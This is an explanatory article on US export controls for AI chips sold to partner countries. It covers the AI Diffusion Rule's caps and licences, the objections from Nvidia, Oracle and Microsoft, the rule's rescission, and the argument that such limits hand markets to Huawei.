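# US chipmaker and hyperscaler lobbying against limits on AI chip sales to partner countries

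## AI chip exports, licences and the companies involved

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the powerful ones, and US law controls where those may go. The first broad US controls, written in October 2022, were aimed at China. Since January 2025, much of the argument has been about partner countries, which cooperate with the United States and are under no US arms embargo. Some, like Japan, are treaty allies, while others, like Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), are not. Officials and members of Congress have tried to cap, license, delay or monitor sales to these countries. Chipmakers have fought many of those limits, and so have the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle), though the two groups have not always wanted the same thing.

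### What the chips do and how regulators count them

Training a model means repeating simple arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, an enormous number of times. An AI chip does thousands of these multiplications at once, but training a large model still takes many chips. A Biden administration order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations to the government. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and might sustain 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 8,000 years on one H100, a year on 8,000 of them, and a month on 100,000. Limiting the number of chips in a country therefore also roughly limits what anyone can train there and how soon.

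The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department. BIS (2023) argued that chip exports matter militarily because models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

To control chips by power, regulators need a number for it. Theirs is total processing performance, or TPP:

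TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

TPP includes bit length because a chip can usually do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so multiplying speed by bit length gives nearly the same score for either. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Its predecessor, the A100, scores 4,992. The October 2023 rule set the threshold for the most tightly controlled class of chip at 4,800, just below the A100's score, and added a test of performance per unit of chip area that covers some smaller chips.

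TPP can be added up across a shipment, which makes quotas possible. A thousand H100s, for example, come to 15.8 million. Such totals mean little to most people, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, usually by dividing by the H100's TPP. An A100 is then about a third of an H100. The measure is crude because TPP leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which matter a good deal for running a finished model. Nvidia's H20, which the company designed to fall under the 2023 line, counts as only 0.15 of an H100 but has more memory, and it is much closer to the H100 at running finished models than that fraction implies.

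### How a licence works

Each controlled product has an entry on a Commerce Department list that gives the reasons for controlling it. A chart of countries shows where each reason makes a licence necessary, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in its guide to the list. A licence requirement means only that the seller must have the government's permission before a given export. It also applies to re-exports, so a buyer in Malaysia may need permission to ship controlled chips on to a third country. The requirement did not clearly cover remote access, which is the use of chips over a network without owning or importing them. A BIS rule of November 2026 addresses that gap.

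US export rules sort countries into lettered groups. Group A:5 includes the closest partners, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and A:6 is a second tier of friendly countries. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national-security concerns, and D:4 covers those that raise concerns about missile technology; both fall between the partner and embargo groups. A country can belong to several of these groups or to none.

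The 2023 rule required a licence to export advanced chips to countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6. Among partner countries, exports to Saudi Arabia, in D:4, needed a licence, as did exports to the UAE until BIS moved it to A:5 in July 2026. Malaysia was in none of the three D groups, so a Malaysian company could buy the chips without a licence. The requirement also applied to any buyer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, was in a D:5 country, wherever its data centre was.

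A seller's chance of getting a licence depends on which review policy applies. The 2023 rule set a presumption of approval for most D:1 and D:4 destinations, and a presumption of denial for D:5 countries and companies headquartered there. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, but exporters can always apply, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted in a September 2025 announcement included in its *News and Updates* (2026). Case-by-case review falls between the two, and BIS has used it since January 2026 for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips.

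A licence exception lets a seller who meets published terms ship a product without applying for the licence it would otherwise need. One exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers many military and dual-use goods shipped to A:5 countries. The 2023 rule created another for certain chips, called Notified Advanced Computing, which requires sellers to notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a licence.

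A licence application for AI chips must state their combined total processing performance (TPP) and include a purchase order, which generally determines how much the licence covers, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. Even if the buyer's government is friendly, the seller therefore gets permission for a set quantity and must apply again if the buyer wants more.

In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world. In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new obligations. It later confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*.

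### Kinds of limit

Licences are only one way to restrict chip sales to partner countries. The table classifies the different types of restriction. Its examples of a cap, monitoring and an end-use control come from *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block. The other examples come from BIS rules and announcements.

| Kind of limit | How it works | Example |
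| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap | Sets a maximum quantity for a country or company | The AI Diffusion Rule set chip caps for most countries outside a group of 18 allies |
| Licence | Makes each sale wait for permission | The 2023 rule required licences for Saudi Arabia |
| Condition | Allows the sale in return for something | The UAE promised to match its own data-centre spending with investment in the United States |
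| Priority for domestic buyers | Puts American customers first in the queue | A seller of H200s to China must show that the sale takes no production capacity from US customers |
| Monitoring | Makes the seller or operator report on the chips | The AI Diffusion Rule let companies exceed the caps if they accepted reporting and security rules |
| End-use control | Turns on what the buyer will do with the chips | Guidance of May 2025 warned that a sale may need a licence if the seller knows the chips will train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in an embargoed country |

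Real rules combine different kinds of control, which vary in how much anyone has to know for them to work. A cap applies to trustworthy and dishonest buyers alike, and an official can check it by adding up shipments. An end-use control doesn't restrict honest buyers, but it works only if the seller learns, or can't plausibly deny knowing, what happens inside someone else's data centre. Many of the limits are meant to prevent diversion, in which an approved buyer or country passes chips on to a forbidden one.

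### Who earns what

Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD sell chips. In November, Nvidia announced revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, about twice the figure of a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data-centre products. Of the data-centre revenue, $60.1 billion came from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to the second group had nearly tripled in a year. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive through the disputes over partner sales, had resigned on 12 November, before the company reported these results. PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reported that Colette Kress, the finance chief, had taken over as interim head.

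It is hard to determine how much of this money comes from abroad. Nvidia (2026) reported that customers headquartered outside the United States supplied 38 percent of its $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026, and 30 percent of its revenue over the half-year. In the quarter, Taiwanese customers accounted for $27.0 billion and Chinese customers, including those in Hong Kong, for $7.9 billion. Other foreign customers, including those in Germany, Japan and the Gulf states, accounted for $1.3 billion, a little over 1 percent of the quarter's revenue.

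The 38 percent is the best published figure for Nvidia's foreign business, but the share of its chips that end up in partner countries could be well above or below it. Nvidia assigns revenue by the headquarters of its direct buyers, many of which are manufacturers that build the chips into servers for other companies. Several of the largest are in Taiwan. Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the year to January 2026 was for end customers in the United States and Europe, according to the extract from its annual report in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. The method also undercounts chips used abroad, since a chip that Microsoft buys for a data centre in Malaysia counts as an American sale.

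Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. Partner countries are most of the foreign market it has left, so its foreign growth has to come mainly from them.

Hyperscalers buy chips by the hundred thousand, install them in their own data centres at home and abroad, and rent out the computing power or use it for their own products. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, so they compete with Nvidia as well as buying from it. In a partner country, hyperscalers care about whether they are allowed to bring chips into their own data centres and who else is allowed to do the same.

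Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro depend on both groups because they build chips into servers and sell them to cloud providers, companies and governments. AI developers like OpenAI also depend on both, since they run their models on Nvidia's hardware, often in data centres that other companies own. These businesses now have closer financial ties than ordinary sales would create. In August 2026, for example, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments on an Ohio campus where OpenAI will be the tenant and where, with limited exceptions, only Nvidia's equipment will run.

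### Where the companies' interests part

A plain cap on AI chip sales to a country hurts both chipmakers and hyperscalers. Nvidia loses local buyers, and Microsoft or Oracle has less room to expand its own data centres there. A US-company exemption frees companies headquartered in the United States from a limit that still applies to others in the same country. With this exemption, the US hyperscalers can build where their local rivals can't, but Nvidia still loses those rivals as customers.

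Nvidia has good reason to want those customers. A chipmaker that depends on five giant buyers, some of which are designing replacements for its product, is in a weaker position than one with hundreds. Consistent with this, in the quarter to July 2026 Nvidia began a scheme in which selected AI clouds buy its hardware and it commits to rent capacity from them. The clouds may sell that capacity to someone else if they can get a better price. Nvidia's commitments had reached $36 billion by the end of the quarter. It also listed sovereign customers, meaning governments and the bodies that buy for them, among its sources of growth outside the hyperscale group.

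Chipmakers' and hyperscalers' interests differ more when chips are scarce. Nvidia told investors in the same filing that it faced supply constraints. During a shortage, a rule giving American buyers priority would not necessarily reduce Nvidia's current sales, because American buyers would take the chips that foreign buyers could not. It would limit Nvidia's choice of customers and perhaps weaken its future position abroad, while an American hyperscaler waiting for a delivery might benefit. Monitoring rules would also affect the two differently. A requirement to build location checks into chips would fall first on the chipmaker, while a requirement to check who rents computing power would fall on the cloud provider.

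Companies do not always follow these incentives. A hyperscaler may accept a rule it dislikes, or oppose one that would help it, to stay on good terms with a supplier or a foreign government.

### Making a limit, applying it, punishing a breach

People who ask whether Washington "enforces" its AI limits can mean any of three acts, done at different times and often by different officials.

Congress can limit chip exports by statute and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can do so by regulation, and industry has a recognised place in the process. The controls of October 2022 drew 43 relevant public comments on 78 topics. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's claim that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap left by American sellers. BIS also consults standing advisory committees that include company specialists, and said it had worked extensively with them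 on the chip thresholds before it revised the rule in 2023. It also said that when it considers a security concern urgent, it issues the rule first and takes comments afterwards.

The next stage is applying the limit to a particular buyer. Officials can approve an application, refuse it, attach conditions or let it wait, so a government can loosen a rule without changing its text. The AI Diffusion Rule is the extreme case, because BIS announced that it would not apply the rule even though it was in force. Outsiders also see this stage least. With narrow exceptions, the law requires BIS to keep licensing information confidential unless it finds that release is in the national interest, so pressure over a single licence can leave almost no public trace.

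Penalties are the last stage of enforcement and often come years after the breach. In February 2026 the American company Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping chip-making equipment through its South Korean subsidiary to a blacklisted Chinese company in 2021 and 2022. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. Companies from allied countries can be penalised too. In June the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million, half the value of the sensors and software it had supplied to Huawei without a licence. Both companies were punished as sellers to China, and neither case involved AI chips. If a data-centre operator in a partner country breaks its terms, BIS can also refuse its next licence or blacklist it, and either step takes a customer away from an American company.

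## The AI Diffusion Rule and why the companies opposed it

The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to export the most powerful chips to any country, but waived or eased that requirement depending on the buyer's country and security arrangements. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule.

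A shorter part of the rule controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone running a copy of a model needs them. The companies objected mostly to the part about chips.

### Three groups of countries

BIS put 18 partners in the most favoured group. Twelve were European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The agency's two criteria were whether the government had taken measures against diversion, and whether local firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served interests shared with the United States. A company based in one of these countries could import any number of chips into the group without a licence once it had signed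 a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, and not to rent them to such companies for training the largest models.

BIS changed nothing for the destinations it restricted most. It already presumed that it would refuse licences for China, Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo.

All other countries fell into a middle group, which commentators called Tier 2. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS (Harithas, 2025), compared the three groups to first class, coach and no ticket. The middle group included some close American partners, among them Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel (Fortune, 2025). Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group. BIS published no assessment of individual countries, so Polish officials could not tell from the rule which criterion Poland had failed.

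### What a middle-group country could import

A buyer in the middle group could get chips in three main ways. The simplest was a small order. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a licence if the seller shipped directly, collected a certificate from the buyer and sent it to BIS. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so this came to 1,700 H100s. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a conglomerate could not get more by ordering through subsidiaries. BIS counted only licensed chips towards a country's cap, so small orders did not use it up.

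For anything larger, an ordinary buyer needed a licence, and here the country cap applied. It was 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900

A middle-group country could import about 50,000 H100s under licence by the end of 2027, shared among all its ordinary buyers. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until the country reached this cap, and refuse them after that. Chips imported before 2025 did not count, and chips that failed or left the country stopped counting. A government that gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips could have its cap as much as doubled. Because BIS set the cap in total processing performance (TPP), more powerful chips would use it up faster. A country buying processors twice as powerful as the H100 could import only about 25,000 of them.

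BIS described this allowance as enough for any model "short of the frontier". That was roughly true for 2027 but less so at the start. In about two months, 50,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which BIS began to control a model's weights. A country that put its whole allowance in one data centre could have trained such a model, though BIS expected leading developers to build clusters many times larger by the end of the decade.

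The third way in was through an approved operator, which the rule called a validated end user. A company with its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 partners could apply for universal approval, a single authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It came with limits on where the company put its computing power:

- It could place no more than 25 percent of its total in middle-group countries.
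- It could place no more than 7 percent in any one of them.
- An American company could place no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

A US hyperscaler with a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 of them (7 percent) in a single middle-group country such as Poland, and up to 250,000 (25 percent) across the whole group. If it had used its full 7 percent in each country, it would have reached the 25 percent limit in the fourth. It would have had to keep at least 500,000 chips in the United States.

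Companies from the middle group could apply for national approval, which covered one country at a time. The limit for each company in each country started at the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rose to 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought developers would need for the most advanced models.

| Limit | TPP | H100s, approximately |
| --- | --- | --- |
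| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap for licensed sales, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap after government assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| Nationally approved operator, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Nationally approved operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The rule gives these limits only in TPP, but they equal nearly round numbers of H100s, so BIS probably chose them in H100s and then converted them to TPP.

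The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that chips bought by approved operators of either kind did not count towards the country cap, so a country could have exceeded 50,000. Four approved US hyperscalers with a million H100s each could together have put 280,000 in Poland, and one approved Polish company could have added 320,000 by 2027. The Polish company's limit was higher than that of any one of these hyperscalers, which would have needed about 4.6 million H100s for 7 percent of its total to reach 320,000. But the Polish company's approval depended on an arrangement between the two governments, and it would have had to give BIS a list of its customers.

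To be approved, every operator had to meet the security controls associated with FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and pay for an outside audit every year. Each data centre needed either roving guards around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators had to report their chip counts to BIS twice a year and show that they did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. They also needed permission to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations in a middle-group country. BIS could withdraw approval from an operator that broke the terms.

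### The government's reasons

BIS gave diversion as one reason for a worldwide licence requirement, citing press and other public reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. Under the 2023 rule, a local company in Malaysia needed no licence, so BIS had no routine way of knowing how many chips went there or who received them. A worldwide requirement would have given BIS this information.

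The risk of diversion doesn't explain all of the limits. Under the 50 percent limit on American companies, a data centre in Germany or Japan counted as foreign, although BIS had placed both countries in its lowest-risk group. That limit concerned where the largest clusters would be. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the United States must not "offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run on "American rails". These two aims partly conflict, because selling AI to the world requires data centres abroad. BIS wrote that US developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead.

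The country caps were also meant to give the United States leverage, and were low partly so that buyers would have a reason to escape them. BIS wrote that the caps would encourage companies to accept the security conditions for approved status. Governments had a similar incentive, since assurances to Washington could double their cap and their companies' national approvals depended on an arrangement with the United States. This could work only while buyers had no good alternative to American chips, which is why much of the later argument was about Huawei.

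BIS also argued that spreading the largest clusters and most advanced model weights in stages would give developers and governments time to study each generation's risks and prepare protections before it reached the rest of the world. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the policy would manage such risks without stifling innovation, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*.

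Nobody could check that claim from the rule itself. BIS estimated that it would receive 800 more filings but published no estimate of lost sales. The companies also gave no calculation for most of their predictions of harm.

### Nvidia's objection to controlling mainstream chips

Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied unsuccessfully against the rule before its release, Fortune (2025) reported, citing the *New York Times*. On the day of the release, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice-president of government affairs, published a statement unusually harsh for a company that would soon need the government's permission to export. Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass" and said it looked forward to a return to the policies of the first Trump administration.

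The statement does not mention the country cap, the 18 favoured partners or the approved-operator scheme. Nvidia objected to any US government control over worldwide sales of what it called mainstream computing. In a separate comment quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Is Furious Over Biden Admin's Sweeping Tech Export Restrictions*, Finkle also said it made no sense to control "everyday" data-centre products. A higher cap or a longer list of favoured partners would not have resolved this objection.

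Nvidia's most specific factual claim, that the rule would control technology already found in gaming PCs, was misleading. The licence requirement applied to any chip above the performance threshold, whatever its purpose, which might include a powerful gaming processor. But BIS also widened an existing exception so that chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres could go to any country outside the embargoed group without a licence. Nvidia was right if it meant that gaming and data-centre chips share much of their design, but that has little bearing on whether a government should track 50,000 data-centre chips.

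Nvidia thought of the H100 as a "mainstream", general-purpose product that hospitals and manufacturers use. BIS was concerned with what tens of thousands of them can do together, so it exempted small orders. A hospital could have bought a few hundred H100s without a licence, though its supplier would have had some paperwork. Nvidia's case was stronger for a national telecoms company or a large local cloud provider, which might want 10,000 chips for ordinary business and would have had to compete for a share of the cap or go through approval.

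Nvidia also complained that officials had drafted the rule in secret and without proper legislative review. BIS listed the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies in its account of the policy review, but no companies. But the contents were hardly secret by January, when Oracle was publicly attacking a near-final draft. Congress had also exempted BIS's export rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal first. BIS used this exemption, then allowed 120 days for comments before companies had to comply.

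The rule's text offers more support for the charge that the administration was trying to "rig market outcomes". A hyperscaler in Seattle could get one approval for most of the world, while a cloud company in Warsaw or Kuala Lumpur needed a separate approval for each country and an agreement between governments. Nvidia wanted to keep those foreign cloud companies as customers.

Nvidia's broadest claim, that the rule would do nothing for US security, is hard to accept. Even a badly designed licence requirement would have given BIS information it lacked about where large numbers of chips were going. It is fair to ask whether that information justified the burden on partners, but Nvidia did not discuss this.

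### Oracle's objection to licensing the whole world

Oracle made the longest case against the rule. Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president, began arguing against it in December 2024, when it was still a proposal. *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024) judged the rule worse than the Clipper Chip, a failed government scheme of the 1990s to keep official access to encrypted phone calls. Glueck predicted that the rule would give most of the world's advanced AI business to China.

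Glueck (2025) followed on 5 January with *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, a detailed attack on a draft of the rule. Glueck wrote of 20 favoured countries and 60 days to comply, but the final rule had 18 partners and 120 days.

Unlike Nvidia, Oracle said which controls it would accept. Glueck agreed that the government should control the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and the training of frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence. He wanted officials to find out where the very large clusters were, who controlled them and who their customers were, and then regulate those clusters. He objected to doing this by licensing ordinary cloud computing everywhere. He wrote that GPUs had become a routine component of cloud services for banks, hospitals and shops, and that hundreds of data centres held too few of them to matter for national security.

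BIS partly shared this view, so it exempted small orders. Glueck dismissed the exemption as almost meaningless because he believed it was subject to country-wide caps. The final rule capped the exemption at 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, with no national total. That would have been generous for a hospital but of little use to Oracle, since all of a company's subsidiaries shared one limit. Glueck was still right in practice that a global cloud provider would have had to seek universal approval.

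Glueck was also right that approval would be expensive. He wrote that Oracle had been through the FedRAMP High process and that commercial data centres abroad had no reason to meet such a standard. The final rule required the FedRAMP High controls and applied the main physical requirements, including a ban on windows in server rooms, to all of an approved operator's data centres. BIS gave companies until January 2026 to meet the costliest requirements, but it didn't exempt existing sites.

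Several of his other questions had answers by the time the rule appeared. He had asked whether replacing old chips would count against a country's cap. It would not if the old chips were out of service, because BIS subtracted chips lost to failure or resale. He had also asked about cases where one company owned the chips and another ran the data centre, and in those cases both companies would need approval.

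Glueck's largest claim was that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent. He cited a newspaper article and showed no calculation. The rule put no cap on what customers in the United States and the 18 partners could buy for use at home. For the loss to reach 80 percent, American chip companies would have had to make at least four-fifths of their sales in the remaining countries and lose all of them. He may have been counting countries instead of sales, but a count of countries is a poor measure of lost business.

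On diversion, Glueck argued that supply chains were tightly controlled and that nobody could secretly remove large numbers of chips from an American cloud provider's data centre. The second point is plausible, but it doesn't answer BIS's concern about chips that Chinese companies buy through foreign subsidiaries, which don't have to enter an American company's data centre at all. The point works better as an argument for treating the US hyperscalers differently from other buyers, which BIS did.

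Yet Oracle did not want protection from foreign competition. Glueck wrote that the rule's supporters in government claimed to be giving US hyperscalers that protection, and replied that "we don't need a ride". One reason may be that the protection was worth more to some companies than to others, because the limits were shares of each company's total. A provider with 200,000 H100s could put only 14,000 in any one middle-group country, a fifth of what a rival with a million could. A company that was small at home and growing fast abroad would have reached its limits first. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an article in a chip-industry newsletter, contrasted Microsoft with Oracle in its headline, "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears".

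Oracle kept up its campaign after the rule was published. In February, Glueck (2025) argued in *America Last* that the technology industry and Washington's China hawks agreed completely on the need to beat China in AI, chips and cloud computing, but disagreed on how to do it.

### Microsoft's objection to caps and second-tier status

Microsoft asked for much less than Oracle or Nvidia. In February 2025, Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* asked the new administration to remove the caps and the middle group but keep the security standards. Microsoft praised the strict requirements on data-centre operators as a protection against diversion, and wanted the Commerce Department to have enough money to enforce them. Glueck considered FedRAMP High too restrictive, but Microsoft thought the government could strengthen the security rules further.

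This position was consistent with concern for national security, and it also suited Microsoft. A large cloud company can spread the cost of guards, audits and staff checks over many data centres. If the US government had kept the standards but dropped the caps, Microsoft could have built as much as it liked in Poland or the UAE, while smaller competitors there would still have needed approval.

Microsoft complained mainly that customers in countries such as Switzerland, India and Saudi Arabia now worried about whether they could buy enough computing power in future, and that they would look for other suppliers, meaning Chinese ones. Judging by its own figures, the rule probably would not have constrained Microsoft soon. It planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, and said that a solid majority of its computing power would stay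 there. It had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland, less than 1 percent of the $80 billion. Spending is an imperfect guide to computing power, and the 25 percent limit on the middle group as a whole might have constrained Microsoft before the 7 percent limit on any one country did. Still, Microsoft did not name a project that the rule would have stopped.

Even so, the customers' worry was reasonable. A bank planning its systems for ten years cares about what US policy might be in 2030, and BIS had fixed its allocations only to 2027, with annual reviews after that. The insult to countries like Poland also mattered. Microsoft pointed out that the United States was pressing Europe to buy more American goods while telling Poland that it could not count on buying more AI chips. BIS never explained why it put Poland in the middle group, and the rule's text addressed this objection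 less than any other the companies raised.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, took a position closer to Nvidia's. Its president, John Neuffer, said the rule would hurt American chipmakers by surrendering strategic markets, Fortune reported. The harm would have depended on who built the data centres. If Microsoft had bought the chips for a site in Poland that a Polish company could no longer supply, Nvidia would have made the same sale to a different customer. It would have lost the sale if no approved operator wanted to build there, or if the Polish buyer needed to own its chips. Governments often want to own their chips, which made the cap a bigger problem for chipmakers than for hyperscalers.

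Nearly all the opponents said that China would gain from the rule. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that critics expected Chinese companies to eventually dominate the world AI market, much as Chinese drones had spread after Washington restricted American drone exports. That prediction needs evidence about what Huawei can make and sell, which none of the company statements supplied.

### The rule's defenders

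Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the rule's most prominent supporter in the industry. In an April 2025 statement, it argued that computing power was an American advantage worth protecting and that smugglers were already getting chips into China. It wanted BIS to tighten the small-order exception, since a smuggler could place many orders of just under 1,700 chips through different companies. Oracle had called the same exception too small to be useful. Anthropic also asked for more enforcement funding and for government-to-government agreements that would let middle-group countries with secure data centres buy more chips. Anthropic had its own commercial interest, because it competes with Chinese developers and, unlike Nvidia, sells no chips.

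Its point about the exception for small orders is a good one. Ten front companies could together have imported 17,000 H100s a year without a licence, and BIS would have depended on the buyers' own certificates to detect this. But the exception also spared hospitals and universities a licence application, and any general limit on partner sales involves the same trade-off between preventing evasion and sparing small buyers paperwork.

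Harithas was more ambivalent. The CSIS paper praised the rule for covering cloud access and the theft of model weights as well as hardware shipments, since earlier controls had largely missed the first two. It judged that Huawei could not replace Nvidia as a supplier in the short term. Harithas called the rule a "technocratic tour de force" but asked how much it would harm US relations with allies and partners.

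The defenders' best argument is that the rule applied a general formula to partner countries. The limits were public, and any company outside the embargoed countries could apply to buy more. A government that wanted a higher cap knew roughly what it had to offer. The formula's weakness was the list of 18 top-tier countries. The rule did not explain the list, and joining it was hard because the only step laid out for a middle-group government led to a doubled cap rather than a place on the list.

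### The rescission of May 2025

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. It said the new requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Oracle and Microsoft had published similar objections. The week before the announcement, a Commerce Department spokesperson had promised a much simpler replacement.

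BIS went further than Microsoft had asked. It told its enforcement officials to disregard the rule, including the licensing and compliance requirements due to start on 15 May, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In practice, the security standards that Microsoft had wanted to keep lapsed along with the caps. The immediate effect was closer to Nvidia's position, because most partner countries again had no general limit.

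The announcement did not itself repeal the rule. BIS said it would formalise the rescission with a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and issue a replacement later. The journal's record of the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) links it to a planned action titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" and shows 67 public comments. BIS announced the rescission before the comment period ended on 15 May.

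On 7 August 2026, more than a year later, the eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, part of the government's online code of regulations, still set out the terms for companies in the 18 favoured countries. In late August, CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* still reproduced the security requirements for approved operators. BIS had the legal power to repeal the rule sooner, since the exemption that let it issue the rule without a prior proposal also covered repeal.

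Exporters therefore faced written rules that were stricter than those BIS said it would apply. A company shipping 5,000 H100s to Malaysia in June 2025 needed a licence under the regulations but not according to BIS. It could rely on BIS's public statement, but an enforcement policy is easier to change than a regulation. The rule had also rewritten the paragraph containing the 2023 licence requirement for the most powerful chips so that it covered the whole world. When BIS later confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied, it was in effect asking companies to follow the older, narrower version of that paragraph.

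Officials did not have a draft of the promised replacement, a new general rule, until 2026, so most sales to countries such as Malaysia needed no licence in the meantime.

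## The argument that limits hand markets to Huawei

Most of the companies that opposed the AI Diffusion Rule warned that China would gain from it. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, also designs the Ascend line of AI chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's. The argument is that if US law stops an American company from supplying a data centre in Malaysia, Huawei will supply it instead, a substitution known as backfill.

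Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best-known proponent of this view. In remarks prepared for two congressional committees on 1 December 2026, he warned the United States against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G" and letting China take the lead in AI infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*. Huawei sold 5G mobile-network equipment to much of the world, including some American allies, and the United States had no large manufacturer to offer instead. Microsoft had made the same argument about partner countries when it opposed the Diffusion Rule's caps.

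The argument has four premises:

1. A partner that can't buy American chips will buy them elsewhere.
2. Huawei can supply enough chips of sufficient quality.
3. Buyers who switch to Huawei will stay with it, because software ties them to the chip.
4. The influence the United States loses is worth more than the security it gains.

The case against a limit depends on all four. For example, even a partner that is angry with Washington can't switch to chips that Huawei hasn't made.

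### China and partner countries are different cases

Huang's December remarks were mainly about China. He argued that if American suppliers stay out, Huawei will have a protected home market in which to build up its scale, technology and standards. There is good evidence that Huawei is taking over that market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two Chinese chip designers were set to dominate AI server sales in China. Huawei expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The same article quoted Huang as saying that Nvidia had "now dropped to zero" in China. Nvidia later shipped some H200s there under licence, but they brought in less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

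American limits explain only part of this. China's government wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, and it has turned American ones away. Nvidia told investors in August that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s that Washington had licensed.

Partner countries mostly have no national chipmaker to protect in this way. To replace Nvidia in Poland or Malaysia, Huawei would have to win orders against other suppliers, then ship the chips and support them abroad. Its success with Chinese customers is weak evidence that it can do this. Huang's comparison with 5G obscures the difference between home and export markets, because the United States lost the 5G contest in export markets, while the protected market he described is in China.

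In the short run, Huawei's sales at home also reduce what it can export. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, McGuire argued, contrary to Huang, that selling three million H200s to China in 2026 would give Chinese companies enough chips to start building data centres around the world in competition with American ones. Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period, because profits and experience from the home market would help Huawei make better chips and eventually export them.

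### Whether a refused partner would buy from Huawei

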